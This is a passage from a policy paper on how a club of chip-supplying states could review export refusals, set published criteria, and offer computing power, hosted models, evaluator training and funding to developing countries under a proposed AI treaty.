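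By the end of the spring session about forty countries had backed the compromise text, according to the Acronym Institute, although a few non-aligned countries resisted it and the United States stayed out of the discussion. That July the United States rejected the whole protocol, mainly because it thought the inspections would fail to catch cheats and would expose defence and commercial secrets, so neither the protocol nor its consultation procedure was adopted.

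Suppliers never had to vote separately on a review of refusals, so this history doesn't prove that they would never accept one. It does suggest that AI negotiators should avoid proposing to replace suppliers' controls with certificates. Under that proposal, suppliers would have had to trust the buyer's paperwork at a time when the convention had no inspectors. Negotiators would do better to leave the controls in place and ask suppliers to justify how they use them. They should also put the review procedure in the same text as the controls, so that suppliers can't get the controls without the review.

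### Three orders for 20,000 chips

An example shows how such a procedure might work. Suppose the treaty prohibits uninspected training runs above 10^26 operations, and three companies each order 20,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, each cluster could reach the limit in just under five months, so every order warrants careful review. One company is in a country that complies with the treaty, one is in a treaty member under investigation, and one is in a country that hasn't joined. The time limits in this example are illustrative.

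| | Compliant party | Party under investigation | Non-party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption | Approve | Pause the order | Refuse |
| Evidence that would change it | Specific evidence against this order, from the supplier | Evidence that settles the inspectors' concern, from the party | Proof of inspections and controls equal to a party's, from the buyer's government |
| Time limit | 60 days | 90 days, then the committee must decide whether to extend | 120 days |
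| Reasons | The criterion and a summary of the facts | The inspectors' report | The criteria it has not met |
| Review | Independent panel | The treaty's Compliance Committee | Correction of factual errors |

**The compliant party.** The buyer submits its ownership records and the data centre's registration, and its government confirms them. The 60 days should start only after that confirmation, because the buyer's government can cause the delay. The UK government's *Export of nuclear equipment material and technology trigger list requirements* advises most exporters to allow four months to get another government's assurances on nuclear goods, and adds that the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines set no deadlines. If the supplier's officials miss the AI club's deadline, the case should go straight to review, so that they can't refuse an order by ignoring it.

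Suppose the officials refuse an order because they have intelligence that the buyer has secretly agreed to hand the chips to another company. They would tell the buyer's government that the order failed the criterion on resale and that they were unsure who would control the chips. They would not have to reveal how they knew. The buyer could then ask for a review by three people from a list the treaty's parties had approved, none from the supplier's country or the buyer's.

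The panel would see the evidence in confidence and decide within 45 days whether it was specific to the order and related to something the treaty prohibits. It would not have to decide whether the buyer was guilty. The buyer would win if the supplier had shown the panel no evidence, or only evidence that the buyer was competing with one of the supplier's own companies.

Although the panel could not force a supplier to ship the chips, a ruling against the refusal would cancel the denial notice, and other members could then sell to the buyer without consulting the government that had refused. This penalty would work well where several members make the product, because a supplier that refused unjustifiably would lose the sale to a competitor. It would be much weaker against the United States, because few other members could supply an equivalent chip. The panel would therefore send its finding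 to the Compliance Committee, which could act if the same supplier kept losing cases.

**The party under investigation.** An accusation alone should not affect this order, or any supplier could block a rival's customer by making one. But waiting for a final finding would be risky, because the buyer could receive the chips and use them for a prohibited run before the committee decides. The order should therefore pause when the treaty's inspectors formally report a serious breach. The illustrative clause protects a party's good standing until the committee reaches a finding, so it would need another sentence to allow this pause.

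The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a similar rule. If the IAEA reports that a country has seriously breached its safeguards agreement, suppliers should consider suspending transfers of trigger-list items while the agency investigates. If the IAEA's board then finds a breach, the group must hold a special meeting within a month. Similarly, after the chemical treaty's parties adopted a decision on Syria in November 2023, the Australia Group discussed how to carry out measures to stop transfers of toxic chemicals there.

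The nuclear rule sets no limit on how long a suspension may last, but an AI treaty should set one. After 90 days the committee would have to either vote to extend the pause or let the order proceed. It could extend the pause for longer if the party was obstructing inspectors, so that cheating parties would gain nothing by delaying. If the inspectors cleared the party, the presumption of approval would return and the supplier would have to decide within the original 60 days. The guaranteed access to medical systems would continue throughout.

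Suppliers have made no promise to a country outside the treaty and would presume refusal, as they would under the draft superintelligence agreement. Its government could overcome the presumption by accepting the same inspections and controls as a treaty party. The supplier should still say which criteria the country has failed to meet. This takes little effort, and a government that learns it lacks only a register of data centres may decide to create one.

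The company would have no right to a panel, because giving it a full right of review would remove one of the benefits of joining. But it should be able to correct a factual error, such as an official confusing it with another company of the same name. Suppliers would have little reason to defend a refusal based on such a mistake.

Some buyers would still find no seller willing to apply for a licence. The club could let a buyer in a treaty party ask the supplier's government directly whether it would approve a given order. If the government said yes, companies could still decline to sell, but they could no longer use the excuse that the government would have refused.

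### What published rules would cost

The club's members would give up some freedom by publishing firm criteria. They could no longer refuse a qualified buyer because of a trade dispute, or quietly approve a friendly country that didn't qualify. They might also need to change the criteria to respond to an unforeseen danger, and a single member could veto the change. An urgent notice that expires, like the one for new chips, would let the other members act in the meantime.

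Firm criteria don't prevent exceptions, but publishing the criteria makes exceptions much easier to criticise. The nuclear group exempted India from its rule on full-scope safeguards. Because the group had published that rule, everyone could see that it was making an exception, and the members had to explain what India had promised in return.

Publication would also help people who want to evade the rules. A smuggler who knows that officials look closely at orders above a certain size will place smaller ones. The club can limit this by publishing what buyers must do while keeping secret how officials check that they do it. Buyers need to know that they are not allowed to resell their chips, but not which shipping records officials compare or which chips report their location.

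The most serious objection is that a government intending to cheat could meet every criterion on paper. Iraq and Syria both cheated while they belonged to the older treaties. The Nuclear Suppliers Group defends its members' duty to refuse suspicious transfers on this ground in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). It calls such cases "rare but important", because membership of a treaty may not guarantee that a country will keep complying.

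Suppliers therefore need some power to refuse a buyer that appears to qualify, which is why the example lets them act on specific evidence. They could easily use this power to refuse buyers at their own discretion, as before, so the club should publish how often each member uses it against treaty parties and how often the panel upholds the refusal. If such cases are rare, the figures will support the suppliers' argument better than anything the nuclear club has published. Members will also be able to see when one of them has stopped applying the agreed criteria, for example if it uses the power against a third of all qualified buyers.

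## What can the club offer states outside it?

Published criteria only help a country that can meet them. A government with no export control law, no register of data centres and no money for chips would still be unable to place an order. Suppliers call their dealings with such governments "outreach", which can mean explaining the club's rules, helping a country build its own export controls, or providing the technology itself. The older clubs mostly explain rules and help with controls, and leave the technology to companies and the treaties' own organisations.

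Of the things a club can offer, outside states seem to value technology most. Since 2014 the Australia Group has let countries declare that they follow its guidelines without joining. These adherents get very little in return, and there are three of them: Kazakhstan, which adhered in 2015, and Albania and Montenegro, which followed in 2025. China's World AI Cooperation Organization and Pax Silica both offer some prospect of technology. The first started with 29 members in July 2026, and the second attracted 24 signatories in less than a year. The comparison is a little unfair, because signing a declaration is easy, while an Australia Group adherent has to control trade in dozens of chemicals.

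### Explaining the rules

The Australia Group has said it engages with about 50 non-member countries a year. Brockmann traces the figure to a 2014 presentation and notes that it includes briefings by Australian diplomats on changes to the control lists, so for some countries the engagement may be a single meeting.

The Australia Group's larger outreach efforts have become less frequent. From 2012 to 2016 its representatives visited governments one at a time, including those of Viet Nam, Pakistan, Indonesia and China. It then held regional dialogues for Latin American countries in Buenos Aires in 2017, African countries in London in 2018 and Middle Eastern countries in Malta in 2019. Since 2022 it has instead invited selected governments to sessions alongside its own meetings, including in Rome and Berlin, and by mid-2025 it had reported no further regional dialogues. In June 2026 its members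 agreed to do more outreach, both separately and together.

Club officials also speak at events that others organise, such as the Asian Export Control Seminar, an annual meeting in Tokyo. There, a licensing officer from a country with a new export control law can ask how to read an entry on the control list. Officials in such countries also value the practical guides that the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement publish, according to Brockmann. But the clubs explain rules that their members have already decided, which doesn't help a government that wanted a different rule.

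### Helping countries build their own controls

Security Council Resolution 1540 gave many governments a duty they lacked the staff to carry out. It therefore invited countries with the means to help the others. A government can send a request for help to the committee that oversees the resolution, and the committee passes it to governments and organisations that might assist. The committee has no aid programme of its own, and no one is obliged to answer a request.

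The European Union and the United States run the main training programmes. Their experts help draft laws, set up licensing offices and teach customs officers to recognise listed goods. The Australia Group also offers to help any country carry out its duties under the chemical and biological weapons conventions.

It registered an offer to help with export controls under Article X, the access clause of the Biological Weapons Convention. A government that hoped to get a fermenter through Article X could instead get help writing a law that restricts fermenter sales. The help may be useful and may make suppliers more willing to sell, but it fits poorly with a promise of access.

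The training seems to have changed national laws. Brockmann credits it with a significant increase in the number of countries that control dual-use exports, and names Singapore and the Philippines among those whose systems are now advanced enough for them to become adherents or perhaps members. The effect of the training is hard to separate from that of Resolution 1540, which made controls compulsory. Albania and Montenegro had another reason to adopt the Group's rules, because both want to join the EU, whose control list already includes the Group's lists.

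There is much less evidence that outreach has changed attitudes. Kazakhstan voted for all three Chinese resolutions against export controls after it became an adherent. Chile abstained each time. It announced in 2022 that it intended to become an adherent but had not sent the formal notice by mid-2025. Officials from some countries have told trainers that their countries already control the chemicals and pathogens the treaties cover, and would gain little or nothing from the Group's guidelines. They may well be right, since the Group has promised adherents only "a broader range of information".

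### What the treaty organisations provide

The IAEA and the OPCW deliver some of the technology that the clubs don't. Under the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, governments propose projects and the agency supplies equipment, experts and training. Many projects help with things other than nuclear power, such as treating cancer with radiation in hospitals or controlling insect pests on farms by releasing sterilised males.

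In the early 2020s the IAEA asked its members for about €90 million a year for this work. Each government has a target share but can pay less, so recipients can't be sure how much money there will be. The OPCW trains chemists from developing countries, supports their laboratories and runs a chemistry and technology centre in the Netherlands. Its budget is around €80 million a year and most of that goes to other work, so its cooperation programme is much smaller than the IAEA's.

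These programmes have the advantage of being run by a treaty organisation that recipients help to govern. A hospital can get a radiotherapy machine without its government joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The IAEA can also withdraw only part of its help. In 2007, after the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran, the agency's board cut or suspended 22 of its 55 projects there and left medical work in place. An AI treaty could protect its guaranteed medical access in the same way.

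But neither programme settles the dispute over export licences. A country can receive a radiotherapy machine from the IAEA and still be refused a machine tool by a supplier. An AI treaty would have the same problem if it paid for training courses while suppliers kept refusing chips without explanation.

### Five offers for AI

The club's members could make or pay for five kinds of offer. The costs below are illustrative and cover the first year.

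| Offer | Rough cost | Main security risk | Can suppliers withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted models | $240 million for a million users | Users get help with hacking or weapons | Yes |
| Reserved computing power | $625 million for 20,000 H100s | A prohibited training run | Yes if rented; only partly if delivered |
| A capacity-building fund | $3 billion, the UN's target | Skills and equipment can serve other purposes | Only money not yet paid |
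| Training for evaluators | $50 million for 500 people | Trainees learn how to get dangerous answers from a model | No |
| Help in becoming a trusted buyer | $200 million for 100 countries | Smugglers learn what officials check | Not the knowledge, but a buyer can lose its status |

**Hosted models.** The estimate assumes that a million nurses, teachers and officials each get a ChatGPT subscription at the early 2025 price of 20 dollars a month. A bulk buyer would probably pay less. This is among the safest offers for the supplier because the provider can watch for misuse and close accounts. It is less safe for the recipient, whose ministries would send their questions to a foreign company that could cut them off. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said at the November 2026 summit in Barbados that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, Xinhua reported. Hosted access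 falls short of that because it only lets a country use AI, and on the provider's terms.

**Reserved computing power.** Members could set chips aside for public purposes such as weather forecasting, crop research and running models in local languages. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so reserving 200 chips for each of 100 countries would cost $625 million. Buildings, electricity and staff might double that over the chips' lifetime. This would divert very little from paying customers, since 20,000 H100s are less than a thousandth of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026.

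At 40 per cent utilisation, 200 H100s could do about 2.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, one-fortieth of a treaty limit of 10^26, and they would fit easily within the exemption for small buyers suggested earlier. Participants at the Barbados summit wanted governments, businesses and philanthropies to build regional pools together. These would be more efficient but would need closer supervision. Ten pools of 2,000 chips would each take four years to reach 10^26 operations but only about two weeks to reach 10^24, so under the stricter limit even a modest public pool would need inspectors from the first day.

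The club could offer a **capacity-building fund** to pay for the skills, data and connections that make chips useful. This matters most in countries where a donated server would sit idle because nobody could maintain it. Money carries little direct security risk if the fund pays for agreed projects and doesn't buy controlled goods without a licence. But people trained on a public health project could later use their skills for other purposes, and suppliers can't take those skills back.

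**Training for evaluators.** The club could train people to test models for dangerous abilities and check whether their safeguards hold. If a year's training cost $100,000 a person, training five people from each of 100 countries would cost $50 million. The training would help governments judge models for themselves, which the signatories of the September 2026 call on frontier AI wanted every region to be able to do. It would also give developing countries qualified candidates for inspector and panel posts, so that wealthy countries didn't fill them all. Instructors would need to hold back some material, because people who learn to test whether a model will help make a pathogen also learn which questions to ask. Trainees can learn the methods on harmless examples, and a smaller vetted group can do the sensitive tests.

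**The club could help a government become a trusted buyer.** The training would resemble what older clubs offer, but a country that qualified could then buy chips. Advisers would help a government set up a register of data centres, trace who owns a cloud customer and prosecute smugglers. Two million dollars for each country would pay for a small team and some equipment. A corrupt official could sell what the advisers taught, and smugglers would target any country that suppliers had begun to trust, so the checks would have to continue after the country qualified.

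American policy currently relies more on threats. In its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that the Commerce Department may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under American export controls. Such threats may work on a government that could stop smuggling and chooses not to, but they are less useful against one whose few customs officers can't recognise an AI chip such as the H100.

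The training should lead to a stated result, such as a decision on every licence application within 30 days. But the club can't require the training for access. Under the illustrative clause, a treaty party in good standing already has a presumption of approval, so requiring a course would add a condition of the club's own.

### The UN's fund

The four other offers in the table add up to about $1.1 billion, so the Global Fund on AI that António Guterres has proposed could pay for all of them if it reached its $3 billion target. He called for the fund in a February 2026 speech, published by the United Nations, as a way to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power. He described the target as less than one per cent of one technology company's annual revenue, but the IAEA's technical cooperation fund would take about 30 years to raise as much.

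The UN has made more progress on describing the fund than on filling it. The Secretary-General submitted a report on ways to finance it by the September 2025 deadline, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a progress tracker. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* lists some of them:

- bonds that raise money now against what donors have pledged to pay later;
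- debt relief for countries that commit to building AI capacity;
- grants that depend on measurable results;
- joint financing with development banks;
- voluntary contributions from cryptocurrency exchanges.

In July 2026 Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, as Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reported. That September the fund was still a proposal, according to Schoemaker's *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (2026). The UN's network of training centres was further along, since more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated a centre. In November the Barbados summit issued another appeal, asking governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South.

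All the financing options are voluntary, and the United States, the richest potential donor, dislikes the setting. At the Security Council in September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that talks between governments must not become a step towards "global governance" of AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The United States could still contribute, but it seems more likely to fund programmes it controls.

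The club's members could make the fund more dependable by having each supplier government pay a share proportional to its companies' total chip sales. The payment must not depend on any particular licence. Otherwise buyers would suspect that approvals were for sale, as they did when Washington took a share of Nvidia's revenue from China.

### The American offer

The United States already has a programme for supplying AI to other countries, as exports rather than aid. President Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in July 2025, and the Commerce Department now calls it the American SI Exports Program, for "Super Intelligence". Groups of companies proposed complete packages of hardware, data services, models, security and applications. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) counted 78 applications to the programme.

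*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department named the first 33 groups on 16 November 2026. American diplomats will present the groups' packages to foreign governments as a "menu". The groups get faster export control reviews, help from American officials in dealing with foreign governments, and priority for federal financing. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for support for a single deal without offering a complete package.

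A ministry with little expertise may welcome this, because it can buy a working system from one supplier instead of assembling one from ten. Fudan University's analysts, who otherwise criticise the programme, concede that it could greatly simplify buyers' decisions. But the buyer still has to pay, and it chooses from a list another government has drawn up. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Used that way, the programme would do little for the countries that companies now ignore.

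The faster reviews would also be a problem under a treaty with an access clause. If officials can safely review an order from a chosen group in a few weeks, they should be able to review an equally safe order from another seller as quickly. Otherwise, a treaty party that preferred a different package would wait longer for a commercial reason.

The largest deals show that Gulf states gain most from bargaining with Washington alone. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement that will allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar, several times the UN's target for all developing countries combined. In 2025 the United States authorised two companies in Saudi Arabia and the UAE to receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Fudan's analysts report that the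 UAE removed Huawei equipment that year and committed to investing about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years.

Removing Huawei equipment could improve security if the equipment might expose the chips or the models running on them. An investment pledge doesn't improve security, and Bangladesh couldn't make one on that scale. Poorer buyers therefore have the most to gain from a club with published criteria, while rich buyers may see little need for one.

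### The Chinese offer

China's offer to developing countries centres on training and infrastructure, according to *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026), a report from the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Schoemaker points out that the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded there that month, does not make rules. A government can apparently join without writing an export control law or accepting inspections. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told the conference that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning" and that countries first needed the chance to take part in the AI economy. He said Mongolia was ready to work with other countries, "including China".

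China can also offer models with published weights. A government that downloads one can keep using it whatever happens to its relations with Beijing, which no American package or hosted service can match. It can adapt the model to its own language and run it where no foreign company sees the data. Anyone can download these models without joining China's organisation, so they give a government little reason to join. But they make the club's offer of hosted models less attractive.

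China has few chips to export, so the club's best offer is computing power with few political conditions. The club could even supply chips to run Chinese models, as long as the models stayed within the treaty's limits. The US government would probably object, but a buyer that had to give up Chinese software to get chips would have good reason to doubt that the treaty was about safety.

Many governments will accept help from both sides, and the club should let them. Schoemaker, of the United Nations University, argues that arrangements like Pax Silica and China's organisation are workable for countries with something to trade. Other countries, he says, have to wait, and they get computing power and standards on terms they can't set, which he calls "dependency with better access". He wants donors to pay for the expertise these governments need to negotiate and to open the talks to these governments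 at the same time, because neither step works without the other.

### Routes into the club

A government may want a part in writing the rules as well as the goods. To join the Australia Group, it has to go through several steps:

1. It sends the chair a note expressing interest.
2. The members decide whether to consider an application. They do so if nobody objects within a set time.
3. The government applies formally and describes its export control laws.
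4. The members check the application against the published criteria and may ask questions.
5. They decide by consensus.

The early check spares a country from preparing a long application that has no chance. But the Group has made clear that no adherent can become a member automatically, however well it meets the criteria. Brockmann suggests that governments may avoid becoming adherents because it looks like second-class membership. A country becomes an adherent by declaring that it follows the guidelines, and the members neither accept nor verify the declaration.

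An AI club could make adherence worth more by sending adherents draft changes to the control list, giving them time to comment and replying in writing. It could also give them quicker licensing. Because these benefits would be valuable, the treaty's inspectors or other adherents would have to check that adherents applied the rules. A treaty party that chose not to adhere would keep its ordinary right to buy.

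Full membership should be open to more than the states that make or export chips. The club could treat providing remote access as an export, which would make Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand eligible because they host data centres. Taiwan might need a more informal arrangement. Australia Group representatives held outreach talks in Taipei in 2014 and 2016, so a club can work with a government that most of its members don't recognise.

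### Does a larger club decide more slowly?

Each new member of a club that decides by consensus adds another government that can block decisions. If each member independently had a one per cent chance of blocking any given proposal, a club of seven, the size of the Nuclear Suppliers Group when it began, would approve 93 per cent of proposals. A club of 24, the number of Pax Silica's signatories, would approve 79 per cent, and a club of 42, the size of the Australia Group, would approve 66 per cent.

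In real clubs, the ability to agree depends much more on who the members are than on how many there are. The Missile Technology Control Regime, with 35 members, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, with 42, are no larger than the Australia Group, but Russia belongs to both and can block their decisions. In the example above, one new member that blocked half of all proposals would cut the share that the club of seven passes from 93 per cent to 47 per cent, a larger drop than adding 35 cooperative members would cause.

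The club could therefore admit Malaysia or Brazil without slowing its decisions much, if they broadly shared its aims. China would be a harder case. It would bring by far the largest chip industry now outside the club, but it would also gain a veto over controls aimed partly at itself. Members could limit the damage from that veto by letting a large majority decide technical changes to the list, such as a new threshold for memory speed, while still requiring consensus on the criteria and on admitting members. None of the older clubs works this way. Some European governments might join for the veto, and they would have to be persuaded that updating the list faster was worth giving up part of that power.
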